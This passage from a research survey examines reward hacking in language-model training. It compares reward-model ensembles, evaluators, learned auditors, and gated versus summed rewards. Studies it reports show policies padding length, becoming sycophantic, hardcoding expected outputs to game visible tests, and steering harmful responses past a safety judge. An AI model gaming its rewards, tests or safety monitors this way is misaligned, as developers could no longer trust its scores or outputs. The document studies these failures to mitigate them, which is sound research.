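*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gao's test for overoptimization but replaces the gold model with an external benchmark. In both of the paper's tasks, counselling and creative writing, the reward-model score rose while the benchmark score fell. In creative writing, where the reward model had learned from human preferences over stories, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 by the end of training. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

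## Independent evaluators and human raters

A judge that did not label the training data can expose an error that all the proxies share. This judge may be a larger reward model, a language model prompted to compare two responses, or a person. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it, because the policy has learned to exploit that model.

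Two reward models may be only partly independent, because they can share preference data, an underlying network or both. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early check by Anthropic researchers, who trained two reward models on separate parts of one preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to judge it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this gap understated the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

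### Reward models with a common origin

To find out how much sharing a pretrained network matters, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a finetune ensemble consists of five that share one pretrained network, like the ensembles in Coste's experiments.

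The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but optimization revealed differences between them. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. The average rose by 1.96 points under reward models with the same pretrained network and by 1.68 under those with other pretraining seeds. A judge from the same pretrained network would therefore have missed about half of the gap between 2.21 and 1.68.

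Their main evaluator was T5-XXL, a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data. Against the starting policy, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% on Reddit summaries with best-of-64, and 77.9% on assistant replies with best-of-32. The ensembles did better:

| Aggregation rule | Reddit, finetune | Reddit, pretrain | Assistant, finetune | Assistant, pretrain |
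|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

On the Reddit task, the kind of ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining rewards, since the worst pretrain ensemble beat the best finetune ensemble. The rule mattered more on assistant replies, since the finetune ensemble with the mean beat every pretrain ensemble except the one that also used the mean. The mean came first in every column, although more cautious rules slightly beat it on Reddit summaries when the reward models had 220 million parameters.

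Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and overoptimization appeared. These are the T5-XXL scores for assistant replies with the smallest reward models, at three strengths of the KL penalty:

| Reward | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

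For all three rewards, the score falls as the penalty weakens, but it falls later and less for the pretrain ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score is still rising at 0.01, the weakest penalty tested.

T5-XXL was fine-tuned on the same preferences as the proxies, so Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated responses with PaLM 2, a larger Google language model that had not seen the preference data. Because such evaluators can favour a position, they prompted PaLM 2 with each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. With best-of-n, single reward models were again worse than ensembles on both tasks, but pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles only on Reddit summaries. After reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization than the T5-XXL evaluation,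 with win rates that fell as KL distance grew. An evaluator fine-tuned on the same preferences as the proxies can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

Some exploits survived even the pretrain ensembles. About half of the assistant's replies became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because summaries that make fewer claims contain fewer errors. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so an aggregation rule had no disagreement to use. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but far from the data all members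 can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They found these exploits by reading outputs and counting features, a method that does not require a judge.

### A logical AND under two judges

Wang and colleagues used the same two kinds of judge to test the log-sigmoid sum. In their worked example, the raw sum ties a response that beats its references with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 with one that does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99, since the log-odds are 2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60. The transformed scores are $\log(0.9\times0.9)=-0.21$ and $\log(0.45\times0.99)=-0.81$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, so with $\beta=1$ the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of

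$$e^{-0.21-(-0.81)}=\frac{0.81}{0.4455}\approx1.8.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, near the top of the range tested, the factor is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. The raw sum produces no preference at any $\beta$.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With $\beta=1$, the raw reward favours the second by a factor of 10 and the transformed reward by a factor of 1.01. A small reward model can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so much of that factor of 10 would reflect its errors.

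Wang and colleagues trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They first optimized policies for one property at a time. They used T5-XXL to check responses against the starting policy's 85th percentile for helpfulness and 95th for harmlessness, and set these thresholds high to separate the methods. They used PaLM 2 to compare each response with a random sample from the starting policy. The transformed reward did better than the raw one under both evaluators at every KL distance. Policies trained on the transformed reward also used fewer lists and gave fewer stock recommendations to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

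The evidence for combining rewards is narrower. T5-XXL was the only judge of those policies, and a response won if it exceeded the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues gave the raw sum a fair chance by trying nine weightings and reporting the best. The transformed sum still won more often at all KL distances, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They attribute its advantage at small distances, where there was little overoptimization, to the AND effect. At large distances the raw sum's win rate also declined. The test favours the transformed sum, though, because that rule was designed for success on both properties. A developer who cares about the average might rank the rules differently. T5-XXL is also the kind of judge that missed some of the overoptimization in Eisenstein's experiments, so the size of the gap at large distances is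 uncertain.

### Judges that prefer the exploit

A judge with no connection to the training data can still share the data's biases. People tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this preference from them, and language models used as judges show it too. When comparing aggregation rules, a judge with this bias may give a higher win rate to a rule that lets the policy pad its answers than to one that prevents padding.

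Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, measured how strongly a reward model can learn people's preference for longer responses. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 86.8% of the time when it was the longer one but only 39.3% of the time, worse than chance, when it was the shorter one.

Their evaluation protocol treats length as a second axis. For each method, they train many policies with different settings, such as the KL penalty and the learning rate, and record each policy's average response length and its score from GPT-4. GPT-4 sees every pair in both orders, and the score is

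$$50+100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

so a policy that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 30% scores 60. They then keep each method's Pareto front, the policies that achieve the best score for their length, and compare the fronts at equal lengths. A method that gains only by writing more moves along the front without raising it.

Chen and colleagues used the protocol to test a reward model with two outputs. They trained one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while requiring their sum to predict human preferences. During reinforcement learning they discarded the length output, which amounts to combining two rewards and giving one a weight of zero. This raised the front for all lengths of at least 210 tokens (the starting policy averaged 220). Subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward also helped, but less.

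The same caution applies to human raters. For their human study, Chen and colleagues picked policies with similar average lengths from the two fronts, and eight students compared the responses. The students preferred the two-output reward model's policies at all three lengths. But matching on length only removes a bias that is already known and measurable. Two policies with equally long answers can differ in how many lists they write, and a judge who likes lists will still favour the one that writes more.

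### A gate that learns what to block

Ordinary gates check a condition that the developer wrote. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train the condition. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs the probability $A$ that a response is genuine, and the Hacker earns extra reward for fooling it. In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on

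$$R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. Among responses with high scores, genuine ones keep about 80% of their reward and exploits keep 5–7%. The formula needs positive rewards to work as intended, since multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

Beigi and colleagues measure exploitation mainly by how often a specific bad behaviour occurs. For sycophancy, they measure how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For length bias, they record the number of tokens and the overlap between a summary and a reference. For programming, GPT-4 classifies whether a solution games the visible tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs, and hidden tests check whether the code works. GPT-4o also compares each policy with the starting policy. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy.

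| Measure | Start | PPO | PPO with stronger KL control | Mean of an ensemble | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Gaming the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Hidden tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o win rate, programming | – | 56.8% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 64.6% |

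The gate has the best result on every row among the trained policies. The last three rows also show that GPT-4o preferred ordinary PPO to the starting policy, although GPT-4 classified more than half of the PPO policy's solutions as gaming the tests. KL control reduced the gaming, but the win rate also fell. GPT-4o's preference was not necessarily wrong, because the hidden-test results moved in the same direction, but a study that reported only win rates would have recorded ordinary PPO as an improvement and missed the gaming.

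The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate as an aggregation rule, because none of the baselines has access to the Auditor and Beigi and colleagues did not train a policy on a weighted sum of the reward and the Auditor's score. Much of the benefit may come from the Auditor's information, which a sum could also use. One baseline partly tests this by retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. It reduced gaming to 32.3%, so the exploits account for some of the gain. The study had no human raters.

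### What people have compared

The best-known gated reward with a large human evaluation is the one in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, and combined the two scores as

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\[2pt] R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

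On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the reward is 0.9. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score is never used, so a safe refusal can get the full reward. The threshold is also lenient. It flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

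The helpfulness evaluation compared Llama 2 with other developers' models, including ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon, on about 4,000 prompts. Three raters judged each comparison. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. These results reflect the whole product, including its data, size and several rounds of training. No opponent was a Llama 2 model trained on a weighted sum of rewards, so the raters' preferences can't be attributed to the piecewise reward.

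*Llama 2* also shows that changing the judge can change the measured margin. During development, Meta used its own reward models to track progress against ChatGPT. It then repeated the final comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, because its own models might favour Llama 2. The latest version still won more than 60% of the time, but by a smaller margin than under Meta's reward models.

More recent gates often multiply scores instead of switching between them. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a response with truly unsafe content gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The policy can still score well on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative. Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts doesn't reward such a response more than a plain refusal.

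The study that comes closest to a human test of a gate against a sum is about a search assistant. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained it for the Chinese platform RedNote. Their reward has $m$ basic criteria $s_i$, such as factual grounding and correct format, and further criteria $s'_j$ for usefulness, all scored from 0 to 1:

$$R=\exp\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j s'_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad \delta=0.01.$$

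The first factor is a smoothed geometric mean, which Wu and colleagues call a soft AND. The more criteria there are, the less it penalizes failing one of them. If one of three basic criteria scores 0 and the others score 1, the factor is 0.21. With seven criteria it is 0.52, so an answer that completely fails one of them can still earn half the maximum reward.

Wu and colleagues trained a second policy on a weighted sum of the same signals. The reward system used to train both policies rated the gated one better on hallucination (0.984 against 0.971) and on the use of evidence (0.709 against 0.586), and slightly worse on basic answer quality (0.988 against 0.991). They report that the weighted-sum policy gained usefulness at the expense of the basic criteria. The final scores don't show this, since that policy scored higher than the starting policy on all three groups of basic criteria. The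 two policies may have differed more during training.

They also ran a blind test in which experts compared answers to 1,000 queries and preferred the gated policy to what the paper calls "representative baselines". The paper gives no separate result against the weighted sum for this test, so it doesn't show which rule people prefer. An experiment on live traffic compared the gated policy only with the starting one. Users consumed the gated policy's answers slightly more often (up 1.03% on the platform's measure) and repeated their searches less (down 2.81%). Behaviour on a live platform is an unusually independent signal, and adding the weighted-sum policy as a third group would have allowed a comparison of the two rules.

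*MidPO* (2025) uses human raters to compare complete training methods. Eight raters judged responses to 100 questions, comparing each method with the same starting model. Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint, won 82.3% of comparisons on safety and 65.6% on helpfulness. MODPO, which weights its objectives, won 64.2% and 57.9%. MidPO, which combines a safety expert and a helpfulness expert inside one model, won 86.6% and 72.2%. The results favour constraining safety over weighting the objectives, but the methods also use different training algorithms, which could explain the difference.

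*AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses automated scoring to compare a weighted sum of rewards directly with a gate. The model writes a plan before it answers, and the gate withholds high reward unless the checks on the plan and the answer all pass. For a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the weighted sum with the gate reduced successful attacks by 51.9% and unnecessary refusals by 82.1%. The paper warns against relying on its automated judge alone to assess safety.

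Human evaluation of gated rewards is fairly common, but none of these studies reports a human comparison of a gate and a weighted sum with everything else held fixed.

### How many comparisons a human verdict needs

One reason may be the cost. Suppose that people compare responses from two policies that differ only in the aggregation rule, and that one policy truly wins 52% of the time. With $n$ independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt n$. For an observed 52% to differ significantly from 50% at the usual 5% level, $n$ must satisfy

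$$1.96\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}\le0.02,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge2{,}401.$$

A study of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below 52% as above it. To detect the difference with 80% probability, the study needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.52\times0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2\approx4{,}900.$$

At three minutes per comparison, that is about 245 hours of work. Comparing each policy with the starting policy instead of with the other policy requires far more comparisons. Telling a 52% win rate from a 50% one then takes about 9,800 comparisons per rule, or 19,600 in total.

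The human studies above are mostly smaller than this. The margins in the table are 95% intervals around a 50% win rate, counting each prompt once.

| Study | Prompts | Margin (points) | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 60 per length | ±12.7 | Reward models, at matched lengths |
| *MidPO* | 100 | ±9.8 | Complete training methods |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | ±3.1 | A gated policy and several baselines |
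| *Llama 2* | about 4,000 | ±1.5 | Finished models from different developers |

Having several people rate each pair reduces the noise from individual raters, but it doesn't replace using more prompts, because the policies' relative quality also varies from prompt to prompt. In *Llama 2*, raters agreed least when the two models had similar win rates, which is when precision matters most. The statistic for agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

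Noisy raters also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that one rule produces the better response on 55% of prompts, and that a rater recognizes the better response 70% of the time. The observed win rate is then

$$0.55\times0.7+0.45\times0.3=0.52.$$

To detect this advantage with 80% probability, these raters need 4,900 comparisons, while perfect raters would need only about 780. Human evaluation quickly becomes impractical for smaller differences. The three ensemble rules in Coste's best-of-n experiment were within half a point of each other, and detecting a 50.5% win rate would take about 78,000 comparisons.

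Checking the judge can take far fewer ratings than ranking the policies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studies a safety judge that outputs a probability and passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge. A policy trained on that probability can shift its harmful responses toward ones the first judge confidently rates as safe, so they never reach the stronger judge. In an audit of a Llama model trained this way, human raters found that 13.3% of a flagged set of responses that had passed the judge were harmful. The stronger judge caught none out of ten. At that rate, a random sample of 35 responses from the set would have a 99% chance of including at least one harmful response.

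## Tasks where the right answer can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a script can check answers in place of a judge, and its result doesn't depend on how long or confident the response is. If a policy learns to exploit the combined reward, its accuracy falls, so researchers don't need to know in advance which bad behaviour to count. Differences between aggregation rules are also easier to detect than with human raters. Li and colleagues test each policy on about 1,500 held-out maths problems, with four attempts at each, and estimate the noise at about two percentage points. Many of the gaps they found between rules exceed 30 points.

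Accuracy can still fail to reveal a collapse, because a lucky guess counts as much as a correct derivation. On very hard problems, a policy that only guesses can score almost as well as one that reasons. In one control run, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems it initially solved about 6% of the time. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 20.1%. Training on a plain sum of two rewards shortened the typical response to eight tokens, yet accuracy reached 17.2%.

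### Correctness plus a second reward

The first channel in these experiments is always correctness, and the second is one of four artificial rewards. Two are compatible with a correct answer. One rewards staying under 200 tokens on a maths problem, and the other rewards a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds. The remaining two conflict with correctness. One rewards a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the maths problems, and the other rewards a program that exits within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program on the held-out problems did.

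The runs in the tables below lasted 500 GRPO steps and had no KL penalty. Li and colleagues tried the sums, the minimum, a constraint, the gate (with $\lambda=1$) and two less common methods. MO-GRPO standardizes each channel separately before adding them, and PG-OT scores a response by its distance from the best trade-offs in its group. The table shows the share of held-out maths problems that each final policy solved in at least one of four attempts.

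| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Equal sum, Dr.GRPO | 17.4% | 3.6% | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
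| Constraint | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| PG-OT | 15.1% | 3.2% | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| Gate | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter model ended up giving nine-token answers under every rule except the gate. With the gate, accuracy was about five points lower than with training on correctness alone, but responses were 44% shorter (175 tokens against 310). The gate also produced the highest share of responses that were both correct and short, 33.2% against 20.7% for the equal sum. In the smaller model, its lead was much narrower, at 16.4% against 15.4% for the 0.9/0.1 weights.

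With the negative-answer reward, the 0.9/0.1 weights worked only in the larger model, while the minimum did much better in the smaller one. When Li and colleagues combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, both models were right on fewer than 2% of attempts with the equal sum. With the gate, the models were right on 25.5% and 45.2% of attempts, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when correctness was the only reward.

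The constraint failed. Li and colleagues adapted it from Moskovitz's method to maximize correctness while requiring the second reward on at least half of the responses. Once the policy exceeded that threshold, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy didn't recover, because by then almost every answer was negative and wrong. In most groups every reward was zero, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Li and colleagues did not try the reverse arrangement, in which the constraint protects correctness.

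The brevity results depend heavily on the response limit. The maths runs cut responses off at 512 tokens, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 497, so many of its solutions probably never reached an answer. This gave short guesses an unusual advantage. A 30-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,096 tokens got 57.9% of single attempts right under the equal sum, 66.3% under the gate and 70.8% with correctness alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.6% with correctness alone and 62.7% under the gate. The equal sum and the minimum stayed between 55% and 62%, and the constraint stayed above 60%. Every rule that shortened the responses lost a lot of accuracy, and the gate lost only slightly less than the others.

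The negative-answer results carry over better to the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. There, the gate solved about 94% of problems within four attempts, matching the result of rewarding correctness alone. No other rule in that comparison solved more than 24%.

The program results are similar, though Li and colleagues tested fewer rules:

| Training reward | 1.7B, fast | 1.7B, exits at once | 4B, fast | 4B, exits at once |
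|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness alone | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Equal sum | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Equal sum, Dr.GRPO | 13.2% | 0.8% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8% | 1.6% | 37.2% | 12.3% |
| Gate | 35.5% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

Under the equal sum, 98% of the smaller model's programs and 91% of the larger model's exited immediately when that was the second reward. The gate preserved accuracy, and with the 60-millisecond reward its programs ran about 10–15% faster than programs from models trained for correctness alone. The gate's three-point lead over correctness alone in the first column is about five problems out of 185, so it is probably noise. The table includes no rules that use unequal weights, a minimum or a constraint, so for programs the gate has only beaten rules that weigh both channels equally.

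### Why symmetric rules favour the easier channel

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a small mathematical model. For a given prompt, the policy can produce an empty response, a shortcut or an attempt. An empty response earns nothing. A shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and is also correct with probability $\eta$. An attempt earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is correct with probability $\rho$ and earns nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

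A symmetric rule $f$ treats the two channels alike. If it also pays more for one satisfied channel than for none, the average reward of a shortcut exceeds that of an attempt by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big).$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Even a policy that is very good at solving the problem does better under such a rule by taking the shortcut, because the shortcut never fails to earn its reward. For example, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$:

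| | Shortcut | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 10% | 91% |
| Average reward, equal sum $(P+A)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Average reward, minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average reward, gate with $\lambda=1$ | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Li and colleagues prove that under symmetric rules of this kind, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the fact that raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage. Shortcuts and attempts earn both rewards equally often. Otherwise, a shortcut always earns one reward, while an attempt sometimes earns none, so the shortcut has the higher expected advantage in every group. Empty responses have the lowest expected advantage, so their probability falls to zero. Once only shortcuts and attempts remain, shortcuts do better than average and their probability rises to 1. With the gate,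 the same argument applies in favour of attempts, provided that $\rho$ is above zero.

Shortcuts can take over slowly at first. GRPO changes common responses faster than rare ones, so a policy that starts with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts first produces more attempts. In the example above, shortcuts take about 10,000 updates to reach 99%, and with $\eta=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$ they can take a million. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of training but not whether a 500-step run will collapse. It also assumes $\rho$ is fixed, although in real training attempts succeed more often over time. Whether the shortcut counts as exploitation depends on how much the developer values the second reward.

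### How standardization erases a small weight

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight seems like an easy fix, but the weight cancels in any group without a correct response. If $K$ of $n$ wrong responses are brief, GRPO gives each of those an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}.$$

With one brief response among eight, this is the $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ of the earlier example.

A single correct response can stop training from favoring a brief wrong guess. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and the eight responses are one long correct derivation, one brief wrong guess and six long wrong answers. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and their advantages are 2.63, −0.08 and −0.42, so training slightly discourages the guess. The small brevity weight therefore works on prompts where the policy usually gets at least one answer right, and fails on harder ones.

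At the start of training, most of the prompts are the harder kind. Let $q$ be the probability that four attempts at a given problem all fail. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, $q$ averages 0.86 over the held-out problems. Eight attempts all fail with probability $q^2$, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so at least $0.86^2\approx74\%$ of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figure is at least 85%. Groups with no correct answer become rarer as the policy improves, so the outcome depends on whether the policy learns to solve the problems before it learns the shortcut. That may be why the 0.9/0.1 weights worked in one of the four maths settings.

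Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe in their model when no response can earn both rewards. With $\rho=0.5$, the auxiliary weight must stay below 29–52% of the correctness weight, depending on the starting policy. With $\rho=0.2$, the policy learns the shortcut even when the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the correctness weight. Without the division by the standard deviation, it learns the shortcut only if the auxiliary weight exceeds $\rho$ times the correctness weight. A small weight might therefore do better with Dr.GRPO, which omits the division, but Li and colleagues trained Dr.GRPO only on the equal sum. Their conclusion that no fixed weight is safe applies to weighted sums under GRPO and may not hold for other algorithms.

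Another way to preserve the weight is to apply it after standardization, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. The method standardizes each channel within the group, multiplies the results by the weights, adds them and then rescales the whole batch. Before rescaling, the only brief guess in a group of eight wrong answers gets $0.1\times2.65\approx0.26$, while the only correct answer in another group gets about 2.4 from the correctness channel. The easier reward could still dominate, however, and a gate improved the harder objective more than a larger weight did.

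Standardization also limits what these experiments can show about the log-sigmoid sum, which did well in Wang's comparison. In Li's version, a satisfied channel contributes −0.13 and an unsatisfied one −2.13, so satisfying a channel always raises the total by exactly 2. After GRPO's standardization, the rule is therefore identical to the equal sum, and it collapsed in the same way. Experiments with yes-or-no channels cannot test the benefit that Wang and colleagues claimed for graded scores.

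### Why the minimum fails where the gate succeeds

With yes-or-no channels, the minimum equals $P\cdot A$, so it is itself a gate. Unlike Li and colleagues' anchored gate, it also gives long answers no credit for correctness. In the example above, a shortcut that is right 10% of the time therefore gets the same average reward as an attempt that is right 91% of the time.

The anchored gate gives a long correct answer a reward of $1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks toward zero as $\lambda$ grows, bringing the gate closer to the minimum. Even so, when Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 in the smaller model with the brevity reward, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 12.5% for the minimum and 31.0% for correctness alone.

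Standardization explains the stability. At $\lambda=4$, a long correct answer gets a reward of only 0.2, but if the other seven responses in its group are wrong, its advantage is still $\sqrt7$, because standardizing cancels the scale of the reward. A small credit for correctness therefore stays effective unless it is exactly zero, as it is under the minimum. The same cancellation also makes a small brevity weight dangerous.

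The minimum also rewarded few responses at the start. Only 0.6% of the smaller model's initial responses were both correct and under 200 tokens, and guessing turned out to be the easiest way to produce more of them. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can be above zero only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Every response to the other problems scores zero, so nothing discourages the model from habitually giving negative answers. By the end of training, the larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time.

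*GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when other rewards contribute to the total. This can also happen under the gate. In a group with five short correct answers, one long correct answer and two wrong ones, the long correct answer gets an advantage of −0.44 with $\lambda=1$. However, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage under the gate.

Wrong answers still became shorter despite that guarantee. Under the gate, 55% of the smaller model's responses were short, and 70% of those were wrong. The model probably learned to give short answers to problems it could solve, then also gave them to problems that needed more work, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

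### Choosing the gating channel by drift

The anchored gate requires a primary channel, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. They choose it with a test called anchor election. They train a separate copy of the starting policy on each channel alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved, and pick the channel whose copy moved least. They then discard the copies and start the main training run from the original policy.

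The idea is that exploits tend to be responses the starting policy almost never gives. In the three-response model, a policy that ends up always giving one kind of response has moved by $-\log p$, where $p$ is that response's starting probability. If shortcuts start at 5% and attempts at 45%, the distance is 3.0 nats for shortcuts and 0.8 nats for attempts, so the smaller distance favors correctness.

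Drift is the KL distance between the trained and starting policies, averaged over the trained policy's responses and divided by the average number of tokens in a response. For the smaller model, it was 0.29 nats per token after training on correctness and 3.47 after training on brevity. Correctness had the smallest drift in all eight combinations of model and second reward, by factors of 2.8 to 23. Averaging over the starting policy's responses instead would have selected brevity in the larger model, because those responses almost never include the exploit.

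Dividing by length may matter just as much. If the two copies wrote responses as long as the final policies' responses, about 9 tokens for brevity and 328 for correctness, the total KL distances would be about 31 and 95 nats. By that measure, training on correctness moved the policy three times as far, and the election would have picked brevity. Li and colleagues justify the division as a way to compare responses of different lengths, which is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the choice of scale.

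The test also favours any channel that the starting policy already satisfies. For example, a reward for answering in the language of the question would hardly change most models, so the test would probably select it, even though this reward doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective, and they assume that at least one channel has no shortcut that the starting policy rarely produces.

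### When the gate's condition is the gold signal

The gate wins this comparison partly because its condition is the gold signal itself, so its average reward cannot exceed the policy's accuracy. Training on correctness alone has the same property. The experiments therefore show that several common rules can lose information from a perfect checker and that the gate preserves most of it. They don't show what happens when the gating channel is a learned reward model that makes errors.

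With such a model, the average reward is limited only by how often the gating channel accepts a response, and acceptance can rise while accuracy falls. In an extreme example, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. The runs were small, with 320 sampled responses each, and more than half of the accepted responses were already wrong at the start. The experiment had no second channel, but a gate that relied on this checker would have been open almost all the time and would have given its bonus mostly to wrong answers.

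Anchor election partly answers this. It rejected the flawed channel every time without using the information that correctness is the gold signal. But the candidates in each election included an exact checker. Li and colleagues did not test a choice between two learned reward models that can both be exploited, which a developer training a chat assistant may face. They also list as limitations that the procedure needs extra training runs and assumes a single primary objective, and that their theory covers only two yes-or-no channels. Beigi's learned gate reduced the gaming of tests without eliminating it, which suggests that an imperfect condition can still help.

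### Other comparisons scored by accuracy

Several smaller experiments also compare a gate with an ungated rule and judge the result mainly by task accuracy. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One reward is for a correct answer, a second for deciding correctly whether the question needs extended reasoning, and a third for the quality of that reasoning. The quality score comes from another language model, so this gate isn't based entirely on the gold signal. Multiplying the three rewards worked better than averaging them:

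| Training reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
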